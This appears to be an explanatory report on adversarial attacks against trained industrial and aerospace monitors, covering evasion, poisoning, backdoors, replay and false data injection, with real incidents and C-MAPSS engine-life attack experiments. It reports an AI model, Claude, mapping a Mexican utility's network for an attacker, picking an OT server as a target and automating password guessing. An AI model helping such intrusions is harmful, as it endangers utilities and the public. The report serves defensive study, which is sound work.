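# Adversarial Threats to Industrial and Aerospace Monitoring Systems

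## What do monitoring systems do, and how can they be misled?

A monitoring system, or monitor, is software that reads sensor data from a machine or an industrial process and reports its condition. Airlines use monitors to judge when an engine needs an overhaul, grid operators use them to estimate how power is flowing through their lines, and chemical plants use them to catch a sticking valve before it causes an accident. A monitor outputs a number, a label or an alarm. It doesn't have to control anything, and usually a person decides how to respond.

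Engineers once wrote most monitoring software by hand, from physics and experience. They now train much of it on recorded data, and researchers have found that an attacker can make a trained monitor give wrong answers by altering the readings or the training data. This subject combines adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical behaviour of trained models, with the security of operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes.

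### Four kinds of monitor

Fault diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a system. For example, a monitor might use vibration recorded by a sensor on a gearbox to classify the gearbox as healthy or as having a worn bearing. In a chemical plant, diagnosis uses many sensors at once. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained three neural networks on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. Each network used the latest 32 time steps from 52 sensors to choose between normal operation and 28 types of fault, and was right about nine times in ten.

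Prognostics means predicting when a component will fail from its sensor history. The prediction is often a remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles before the part needs replacing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, describes a fictional operator that wants a model to read an industrial generator's sensor data and maintenance records and warn of a failure 30 days ahead.

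An anomaly detector models normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In a water plant, the tank level should rise while the inlet pump runs, so a level that stays flat is an anomaly, whatever the cause. This approach suits plants with years of normal data and few recorded failures. However, the operator still has to diagnose the problem, and somebody has to decide how large a departure should trigger an alarm. Careful evaluators therefore set a false-alarm budget, the rate of false alarms an operator will accept, before they measure detection. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors at a budget of 0.1%. For a detector that makes one decision a minute, that would be about 1.4 false alarms a day.

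Grid operators monitor the grid with state estimation, which relies more on physics than on learned patterns. Operators cannot measure everything, so the estimator finds the set of voltages and phase angles across the grid that best fits all the meter readings together. It then computes a residual for each meter, the difference between its reading and the value the model predicts. If the meter at one end of a line shows 100 megawatts going in and the meter at the other end shows 60 coming out, no physically consistent state fits both, and large residuals reveal the bad meter. Other checks track measurements over time or look for patterns across the network. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that there are known ways to evade each one.

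### From the sensor to the maintenance order

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which stacks them in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. CISA and ASD's ACSC set out established and potential uses of AI at each level:

| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
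| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection and load balancing |
| 2, local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, alerts to operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance, decision support |
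| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business IT | Workflow planning, joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

A thermometer on a generator bearing produces a small voltage at level 0. A controller at level 1 converts the voltage to a number, and the supervisory system at level 2 collects the number and displays it on an operator's screen. The historian, the plant's data archive, stores it at level 3. A prognostic model uses months of these numbers from the historian to predict a bearing failure, an operator or engineer reviews the prediction, and a planner working in the business systems issues a maintenance order.

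An attacker could enter at any of these points, and the point of entry determines what defenders can still detect from the rest of the plant. Someone who tampers with the thermometer or its wiring makes the reading false everywhere downstream, so comparing the live screen with the historian won't reveal the tampering. A compromised controller can report a false reading while still regulating the machine by the true one. An intruder in the network between levels can rewrite messages in transit. An attacker who alters only the historian leaves the live screen correct, so a defender can compare the two, but the false history still affects both current predictions and the next round of training. The model may already be corrupted when it arrives from a supplier.

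An intruder who can edit the maintenance order directly does not need to fool the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that ordinary security risks remain when a plant adopts AI, and NIST (2025), the American standards institute, treats attacks on the platform around a model as ordinary cybersecurity problems. Attacks on the model's statistics matter most when the intruder controls some of the readings but cannot change the results, or when changed results would be too easy to spot.

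### The vocabulary of attack

A threat model states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Most of the field's terms fill in one of those blanks.

Evasion means changing a monitor's inputs while it is in use so that it gives a wrong answer, without altering the model itself. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which the monitor learns. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) poisoned anomaly detectors for a water-treatment testbed by adding recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal training data. A detector trained on this data may treat the attacks as normal.

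A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. A backdoored engine monitor might work perfectly until one temperature channel shows a certain ripple, and then report that the engine is healthy whatever the other channels show. NIST notes that planting a backdoor through data requires control of the data both in training and in use, because the trigger has to appear at both stages. An attacker who can modify the training code can instead plant the backdoor through the code.

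False data injection means replacing or altering measurements on their way to the monitor. The term refers to how an attack reaches the monitor, while evasion refers to its result, so one attack can be both. In replay, the simplest version, the attacker records a stretch of normal readings and plays them back later. The attacker does not need to understand the monitor, because it has already accepted those readings. The weakness of replay is that recorded readings do not reflect changes such as an operator opening a valve. False data injection used to hide an ongoing physical attack is called a concealment attack, and the best-known example is the malware Stuxnet.

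Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of its training data and design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

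An attacker who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may be nearly as dangerous as one with full access to it. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used the inputs and outputs of a fault-diagnosis model to train a substitute, then developed an attack on the substitute and applied it to the original. Accuracy fell by about as much as under white-box attacks. An intruder who copies a plant's historian and a log of the monitor's outputs might therefore have most of what such an attack requires, although the experiment used simulated data and a real archive would be messier. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly warn that gathering operational data in one place lets an attacker target attacks more precisely.

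An attacker usually wants the monitor to make one of two errors. The first, suppression, makes a failing or attacked machine look healthy. The machine keeps running, and operators who rely on the monitor may miss the problem too, a danger that CISA and ASD's ACSC list under dependence on AI. The result could be a wrecked generator or an injured crew. The second is a false alarm, which first costs money through an unnecessary shutdown or a good part thrown away. The agencies' guidance also warns that erroneous alarms distract staff and lead to further mistakes. In its generator example, the only stated risk is that the operator replaces equipment too early. That is a reasonable concern about a model that errs by accident, but a saboteur would gain far more from suppression.

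An attacker who triggers enough false alarms may also lead the operator to raise the alarm threshold, which makes it easier to suppress real alarms.

### How small changes add up

Most evasion experiments start from a recipe called the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

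Here x is the list of readings, x' is the altered list, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each reading. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope, plus or minus one, and moves every reading by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

That step pushes the model away from the right answer but not toward any particular wrong one. An attacker who wants to suppress an alarm needs a specific wrong answer, such as "healthy". *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) does this for vibration signals by computing the loss for the desired label and subtracting the step instead of adding it. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputes the slopes after each and keeps the total change within ε.

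A linear monitor shows why this works. Suppose it has 20 sensors, and engineers have normalised each sensor's readings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A change of 0.1 is then a tenth of the sensor's usual spread, or 0.2 °C for a thermometer that normally varies by 2 °C. The monitor multiplies each normalised reading by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, adds the results and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

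If the attacker raises each reading with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each reading with a negative weight by 0.1, each sensor adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the score. Together, the 20 sensors raise the score by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. Reversing every change lowers it by 1.0.

If each sensor is still off by 0.1, but up or down at random and independently of the others, the contributions of 0.05 mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their variances add to 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, so the standard deviation of the total is √0.05, or about 0.22. The typical effect is less than a quarter as large as before.

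Suppose a failing machine's score is 0.55 above the alarm threshold. Random errors of this size would silence the alarm in about one reading in 170, and the next reading would probably restore it. The attacker can silence it every time, using little more than half of the permitted change. An engineer who tested this monitor with random noise would therefore find it very dependable but learn almost nothing about how it responds to the attack.

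Adding sensors increases an attacker's advantage over random noise. With n inputs of equal weight, the attacker's chosen pattern shifts the score in proportion to n, while random errors shift it only in proportion to √n. The ratio between them is therefore √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 inputs and would be about 41 for the 1,664 numbers in the chemical-plant window (52 sensors over 32 time steps). However, the number of sensors an attacker can reach matters as much as how cleverly the attacker uses them. An attacker who controls only five of the 20 sensors can shift the score by 0.25, which is hardly more than the noise does by itself.

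For nonlinear networks, the question needs experiments. In a simulated plant, Pozdnyakov and colleagues shifted every value by the same amount, either in a random direction or along the sign of the gradient. Their simplest network had an accuracy of 0.89 on clean data. When each value moved by 0.03 of a standard deviation, accuracy was 0.88 under random noise and 0.54 under attack. At 0.06, the accuracies were 0.76 and 0.51. At 0.30, they were close, at 0.50 and 0.46, because noise alone was enough to ruin the diagnosis. Testing with random noise therefore overstates robustness most when the changes are small, which is also when people and other checks are least likely to notice them. The attacker in this experiment could alter all 52 sensors at every time step, which is probably more access than an attacker would have in a real plant.

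Training on random noise does not fix the fault either. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network for classifying handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A network trained with random errors of the same size as the attack still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%. They attribute this to the linearity described above. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum, so it rarely produces a hard training example.

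Researchers disagree about how widely that explanation applies. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined behaved less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the premise that a network is close to linear around each input. The 20-sensor sum is exact for linear monitors but only an intuition for deep ones. The gap between noise and attack has been measured directly, so it holds whatever its cause.

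Natural errors are not always independent from one moment to the next. As sensors age and lose calibration, their readings drift in the same direction for weeks. *ARTA* (2026) reports tests in which noise that drifted over time degraded anomaly detectors far more than isolated spikes did. Realistic drift is therefore a better test than independent noise. But an attacker optimises errors to push readings in the direction where the monitor is weakest, which sensor ageing does only by chance.

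### Safety, security and two ideas of failure

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety and security requirements. Engineers may set it out as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs; the international standard IEC 61508 governs it for electrical and electronic systems. Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure, modification or disruption. Monitors don't fit neatly under either definition. During a replay attack, a monitor may respond to its inputs exactly as designed and report a healthy machine regardless of the machine's current condition, because the inputs are recordings of earlier data.

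Safety engineers have traditionally asked how often things fail. They estimate failure rates, add redundant parts and show that a dangerous combination is rare enough to accept. In the linear example, the chance that 20 independent random errors all fall in the most harmful direction is one in 1,048,576, which is low enough to accept if the errors are accidental. Safety engineers do allow for common causes, such as a flood that disables two pumps at once, but such accidents are not chosen to exploit the weights. Security engineers ask what an opponent could bring about. An opponent who knows the weights and can write to all 20 channels can produce the most harmful pattern deliberately, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

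In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security writer Schneier (2001) says that reliable software has to work on "Murphy's computer", where errors and mistakes happen at random, while secure software has to work on "Satan's computer", a phrase he takes from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham.

Fault tolerance and attack detection can conflict within one plant. Control systems tolerate faults partly by ignoring small deviations, so that brief glitches don't disrupt production. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* tested this practice on Tennessee Eastman data by masking deviations below a threshold before the data reached a detector. The masking brought stability but significantly reduced the share of attacks the detector caught.

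## Has monitoring been manipulated outside the laboratory?

Attackers have manipulated monitoring outside the laboratory by replaying old readings to plant operators, switching off alarms and broadcasting false navigation signals to aircraft. As far as investigators have disclosed, the attackers in the cases below targeted people or software written by hand, rather than monitors trained on data.

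### Readings and alarms in industrial plants

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by taking over the Siemens controllers that ran them. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems analyst who published a study of the code in 2013, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The replayed readings went to both the operators' screens and the plant's alarm software, so neither gave any sign of trouble. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives rather than wreck them all at once, so they had to stay hidden for a long time. The public analyses don't describe any monitor based on machine learning at Natanz.

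An older piece of malware, fast16, falsified calculations instead of readings. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the security firm SentinelLabs uncovered it and dated its core components to 2005. It spread through Windows networks and, under certain conditions, corrupted the output of engineering simulation software. One of its three mechanisms acted only when the simulated material reached densities typical of a nuclear weapon. Engineers received distorted results with no indication that anything was wrong. The effect was much like that of a backdoor in a trained model, although fast16 targeted simulation software rather than a monitor, and programmers wrote its triggers by hand.

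In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller is a separate computer that shuts a process down when, for example, pressure passes a limit. It is often the last automatic barrier before an accident. The controllers detected an internal error and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. FireEye, the security firm that published the first analysis, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown unintentionally while preparing to do physical damage. If they had succeeded, the plant might have appeared to run normally while its safety system could no longer respond. The controllers followed fixed logic, and no learned monitor was involved.

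A more recent campaign did silence alarms. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and NSA, 2026) describes attacks since at least March 2026 on controllers in American water systems, energy companies and government facilities. The attackers changed the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without any warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept the controller's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

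*Iran-linked hackers have disrupted multiple US industrial sites* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some oil, gas and water sites had to shut down processes and operate manually. The attackers suppressed monitoring without any knowledge of machine learning. The agencies describe tampering with controllers and displays, not with learned monitors.

Another wave of attacks, in late July 2026, locked operators out of controllers or disconnected the devices by changing their passwords and network addresses, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Some utilities issued boil-water notices or ran their plants by hand for long periods. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota were affected, although state officials said that drinking water remained safe. As of 19 August, federal officials had not formally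 linked these attacks to Iran, according to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. The attacks were disruptive, but they are a poor example of a manipulated monitor because they did not deceive operators, who know at once that something is wrong when they cannot log in.

### False terrain warnings in cockpits

The best-documented manipulation in aviation produces false alarms. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and tells the crew to pull up if the aircraft seems about to hit something. The position usually comes from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. An attacker can block the signal (jamming) or transmit a false one (spoofing). Spoofing can trigger a false alarm by making the receiver report that an aircraft cruising high over flat country is among mountains hundreds of kilometres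 away.

In slides for a regional aviation meeting, the airlines' trade association IATA (2025) lists both false terrain warnings and loss of the terrain function among the effects of interference. The same kind of interference can therefore cause an alarm when there is no danger or remove the protection when there is. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a July update from the European Union's aviation safety agency, also lists "terrain warning anomalies" among the things crews may experience, and stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable. Terrain warning systems of this kind use a map and geometry rather than a learned monitor.

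Interference has become much more common since 2021, though the measures disagree about the latest trend. In a risk assessment from February 2026, IATA (2026) gives these rates of GPS signal loss:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled in four years but barely changed in the final year. The 2025 figure may still rise, because airlines can report events late. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* cites IATA data in which reported jamming incidents rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing incidents by 193%.

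Part of the difference probably comes from what each measure can detect. A jammed receiver loses its position, which shows up in the flight data, but a spoofed receiver may keep calculating a wrong position, which a count of lost signals would miss. Spoofing could therefore keep growing while the rate of signal loss levels off. Incident reports have a different weakness, since they also rise when crews become more aware of a problem. Neither measure counts false terrain warnings, the effect that matters most here, so their frequency remains unclear.

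Total accident figures so far show no sign of a large effect. In its annual safety report, IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, against 1.42 the year before. But these totals combine all causes, so they could easily hide a small increase in accidents from one of them. The more likely harm is gradual. A crew that has heard several false warnings on the same route has reason to hesitate at the next one, which may be real.

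### Is the threat rising?

Attempts to cause physical damage are becoming more common, but successful attacks are still few. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 publicly recorded cyberattacks with physical consequences for industry, transport or infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Most were ransomware attacks by criminals, and many of these affected only business computers. A factory can stop because it can't process orders, even if its controllers still work.

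The number of attacks by states and politically motivated hackers, who usually intend the physical effect, doubled from 7 to 14. Five of the 14 had clear links to the war in Ukraine. In one case, GPS jamming caused a container ship to run aground in the Red Sea. In another, intruders misoperated a Norwegian dam for hours. Such small numbers are weak evidence of a trend. If 21 attacks occurred independently and at a constant rate over two years, 14 or more would fall in the second year about one time in ten. Ginter and colleagues acknowledge that the count is certain to be too low, because many victims don't disclose attacks. Ginter's employer, Waterfall, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells equipment for isolating plant networks.

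Events in 2026 suggest that the increase has continued. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports a CISA warning about attacks on more than 100 exposed controllers in July. This figure is not comparable with the 14 attacks of 2025, because many of the targets may have suffered no physical effect. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The wider power supply was unaffected, and the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown.

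AI has made parts of this work easier. The clearest case is an intrusion into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined the intrusion and describes it in *AI in the Breach*, using more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written. The unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data.

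The attacker had broken into the utility's business network in January and had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT). While mapping that network, Claude identified a server that linked the business computers to industrial equipment, judged it a valuable target, and researched ways in. The attacker then used Claude to try large numbers of passwords automatically. All of them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever entered the OT network.

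The model helped the attacker find the target but not get past a reasonably strong password. Dragos concluded that current models did not give attackers new industrial capabilities, although they let attackers do in hours what would normally take days or weeks. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Nobody reported any attempt to deceive a monitor.

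Six months after the Monterrey campaign ended, US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers, including models designed for safety functions. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in August with the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

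The attackers disguise these scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Their activity might look routine to a security team, because plants expect monitoring software to read from controllers all day. This method differs from deceiving a monitor, but it exploits the same trust.

The agencies call the threat active and say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools. They believe the attackers are probably gathering information and testing methods for later disruption. This activity is evidence of intent and growing capability, but the agencies do not report that it has disrupted a plant.

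Tests of AI models point the same way, with important limits. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the models received information about possible targets and had to assemble the steps needed to reach a given objective. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, success varied widely:

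| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three strongest | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot cut off an abusive user, so the 36.2% is more worrying than its place in the table suggests. However, Frenos measured plans and did not carry out the attacks. In Monterrey, the attacker had a plausible plan and still failed at the login page. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or refusals to help. As a security company, it benefits commercially from concern about such attacks. On the other hand, its researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and a skilled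 attacker might get better results from them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how well AI models can attack simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use during an attempt, and they saw no plateau, so an attacker with more money can get better results from the same model. But the simulated networks had no alert operators, and neither test measured whether a model could hide an attack from a plant's monitors.

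### Do real attackers need to fool a model?

The main objection to research on adversarial attacks is that attackers have easier options. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use three case studies to argue that attackers choose simple tactics against machine learning systems. They were writing about security in general, but the industrial cases above fit their argument. The attackers who replayed readings at Natanz and those who deleted alarm logic in an American water plant did not need to compute gradients. Ginter and colleagues point out that even states have little reason to use a sophisticated method where a simple one works, because defenders learn to recognise an expensive tool once it has been used.

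Many attackers also don't understand the process they want to damage. Kaspersky's industrial security team reviewed about forty attacks from the second quarter of 2026 and, as Help Net Security reports, described many modern attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In one of the exceptions, an intruder at an Israeli food producer knew enough about refrigeration to set the system's valves so that liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, contained an error that made it delete itself before it could act. Its sabotage function, which was supposed to raise chlorine levels, was also unfinished and only added text to a file. Someone at that level is unlikely to work out how a plant's anomaly detector weighs its inputs.

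This lack of knowledge may not last. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos's finding that several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops in 2025. These loops are the chains of sensors, controllers and actuators that regulate a process. The groups collected configuration and alarm files, from which they could learn how a plant behaves and what its operators would notice. A newcomer can use AI models to understand such files. Hiding an attack may also take less expertise than causing damage, since researchers have concealed attacks from detectors while knowing little about the process.

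The low number of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful concealment attack leaves few traces. Fast16 stayed out of public view for about two decades. Dragos found that 30% of its investigations in 2025 began with staff noticing odd behaviour rather than with an alert, and that in many cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attack had occurred. If a bearing failed after an attacker suppressed its warnings, the operator could easily record the failure as an ordinary breakdown. Missing data is not evidence that such attacks have happened, but if they have, counts of known attacks probably miss some.

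Defenders of the research argue, more convincingly, that even a simple attack has to get past the monitor. An intruder may know only how to open a valve, but if an anomaly detector flags the change within a minute, an operator can close the valve again. The attacker then has to disable the detector, feed it false data or accept discovery. On this view, the detector's resistance to manipulation matters even when the rest of the attack is crude.

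The documented cases support this reply for slow attacks. At Natanz, the attackers replayed readings to gain the time they needed to wear down the centrifuges. In the 2026 campaign against American controllers, attackers disabled alarms and altered displays, although the agencies do not say how long the attackers expected to remain hidden. The reply is much weaker for fast attacks. The intruder at the food plant also changed the central controller's credentials, which locked operators out of the system, so even a perfect alarm might not have helped them much. The attackers who changed passwords at water utilities made no effort to hide.

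The reply also depends on there being a monitor to evade. Dragos, which sells OT network monitoring, estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have visibility and monitoring in place. The estimate concerns network activity, so a plant without such monitoring may still have software that predicts bearing failures. But it suggests that in many plants an intruder has no network detector to evade. This will change if operators follow official advice. In their Siemens guidance, NSA, CISA and FBI urge operators to establish a baseline of legitimate behaviour and set alerts for deviations, which is what an anomaly detector does.

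Where a learned monitor exists, its value against a simple attack depends on where its data come from. If it takes readings from a controller that the attacker has altered, it may receive the same false figures as the operators. If it has its own sensors or a separate connection to the existing ones, it can still warn of danger after an intruder has deleted the controller's alarms. It might then be the only warning left, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to deceive or disconnect it. Replay would be the obvious first attempt, but researchers have built detectors that catch it in experiments, and evasion methods become useful to an attacker when simpler methods like this fail.

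The advisories, investigations and incident counts above include no confirmed attack aimed at a learned industrial or aerospace monitor. Investigators may not have looked for one, since the industrial cases concern network intrusions, changes to controllers and false displays, and the aviation figures concern lost or false signals. To establish that someone had manipulated a learned monitor, an investigator would need a record of its inputs and outputs and independent evidence of the machine's true condition at the time. Dragos's experience suggests that many plants don't even record the inputs and outputs.

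## Can an attacker falsify an engine's predicted life?

An attacker can falsify an engine's predicted life in simulation. Since 2019, researchers have raised or lowered trained models' predictions of a jet engine's remaining useful life by dozens of cycles, often with changes to the readings that are hard to see on a graph. They worked mainly with one dataset of simulated engines.

### How a network predicts an engine's life

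C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is a NASA program that simulates a turbofan, the kind of jet engine most airliners use. NASA used it to generate histories of engines that develop a fault, wear and fail. Each history records three control settings and 21 sensor values per operating cycle, mostly temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds at different points in the engine. The simplest subset, FD001, has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, all with the same operating condition and type of fault. The training histories run to failure, while the test histories stop earlier and a model has to predict how many cycles remained. According to *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), C-MAPSS is still the default public benchmark for predicting turbofan life.

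Engineers prepare the data in a few standard steps, which *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) also follows. They select the useful sensors (seven of the 21 never change in FD001), scale the readings to a common range and cut each engine's history into overlapping windows. A window of 80 cycles from 14 sensors contains 1,120 numbers. They label each window with the engine's true remaining life at the window's last cycle. Many researchers cap the label, often at 125 cycles, because an engine shows hardly any wear at first.

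A neural network then learns to turn a window into one number, the predicted life, by adjusting its weights until its predictions are close to the labels. Two common recurrent designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), read the window one cycle at a time and update a memory, which a final layer converts into the prediction. A convolutional network (CNN) instead slides small filters along the window to detect local patterns, such as the start of a temperature rise, and combines them into a prediction.

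Researchers usually measure accuracy by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports an RMSE of 13.28 cycles for an LSTM on FD001. Some of the attack experiments below have an RMSE of only 5 to 8 cycles before the attack, because they use just 37 test engines with long histories, which make their remaining life easier to predict.

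An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate, because the engine may fail before anyone services it. The scoring rule from a 2008 prognostics competition therefore penalizes overestimates more heavily. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, each engine adds a penalty of e^(d/10) − 1 to the score when the prediction is too long and e^(−d/13) − 1 when it is too short. An overestimate of 45 cycles adds about 89 points, and an underestimate of the same size adds about 31.

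### False readings from three sensors

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) describes a hypothetical attacker who attaches a device to an aircraft's data bus, the shared wiring over which its electronics exchange readings. The aircraft sends its sensor data to the ground in batches of 20 cycles, each representing one flight hour, and a model on the ground predicts the engine's life. The attacker knows nothing about the model but knows the range of values each sensor may report, which is on the vendor's data sheet, and roughly when wear sets in, after about 130 cycles for these engines.

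From cycle 130 onward, the researchers altered the readings of three of the 21 sensors: the temperatures at the outlets of the low-pressure compressor and low-pressure turbine, and the pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor. They added either a constant 0.02% or a random amount between 0.01% and 0.05%. The CNN's error rose from 7.5 cycles to 85 under the constant change and 139 under the random one. The GRU was the most robust, but its error still rose from 5.4 cycles to 35 and 44, respectively.

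A change of 0.05% may be larger than it sounds. If a temperature sits near 640 degrees and rises by only 2 degrees as the engine wears, a 0.05% change is 0.32 degrees, about a sixth of the entire rise. As the researchers describe them, the random changes all push the reading upward, so they add up, unlike independent noise, which mostly cancels out in a linear monitor. They average 0.03%, 1.5 times the constant change, and that difference in size might be the only reason they did more harm.

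Mode and colleagues also tried stopping the attack after 20 cycles. The errors were smaller, at 47 cycles for the CNN and 19 for the GRU under random changes, but the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover. The GRU reads 80 cycles at a time, so false readings stay in its input long after the attack ends. A GRU with a 70-cycle window was slightly less accurate on clean data, with an error of 6.9 cycles, but the attacks disturbed it less. Comparing models only on clean data could therefore lead an engineer to choose the more vulnerable one.

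The researchers did not separately test whether the attack transfers between models, but such a test is hardly necessary. They created the false readings without using any network, and the same readings disrupted all three networks.

### Using the model against itself

A year later, two of the same researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, used the gradient-sign method and an iterative version that takes 100 small steps. They limited the change in each normalised reading to 0.3. They then applied the altered readings to networks other than the one they had used to compute them. The errors, in cycles, were:

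| Network under attack | Clean | One step | 100 steps | 100 steps, computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.9 | 18.4 | 31.2 | 30.5 to 31.1 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 13.7 | 26.4 | 19.5 to 28.5 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 18.7 to 24.1 |

Keeping the model secret would have done little to protect the operator. Falsified readings computed using the CNN degraded the LSTM's predictions slightly more than those computed using the LSTM. However, all three networks were trained on data from the same engines. An attacker without similar engine histories would have to train a substitute on other data, and the attack might transfer less well.

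The size of the change is harder to interpret. If the readings run from 0 to 1, as the plots suggest, 0.3 is nearly a third of a sensor's range and hardly stealthy, although Mode and Hoque call it that. They also give 1.4 as the largest permissible value, which makes no sense on that scale. Oddly, the CNN's error reached only 31 cycles under an optimised attack, when tiny, unoptimised changes to three sensors had pushed it to 139 the year before. At least one of the two sets of perturbation sizes probably doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

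Other groups found large effects from changes whose size is clearer. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021) of General Electric's research centre attacked a CNN with full knowledge of the model, using a different C-MAPSS subset. They reported squared errors. The square roots are 15.6 cycles on clean data, 20.5 when each reading could move by 0.025 of a standard deviation, and 38.8 at 0.065. They did not test whether the attack transfers.

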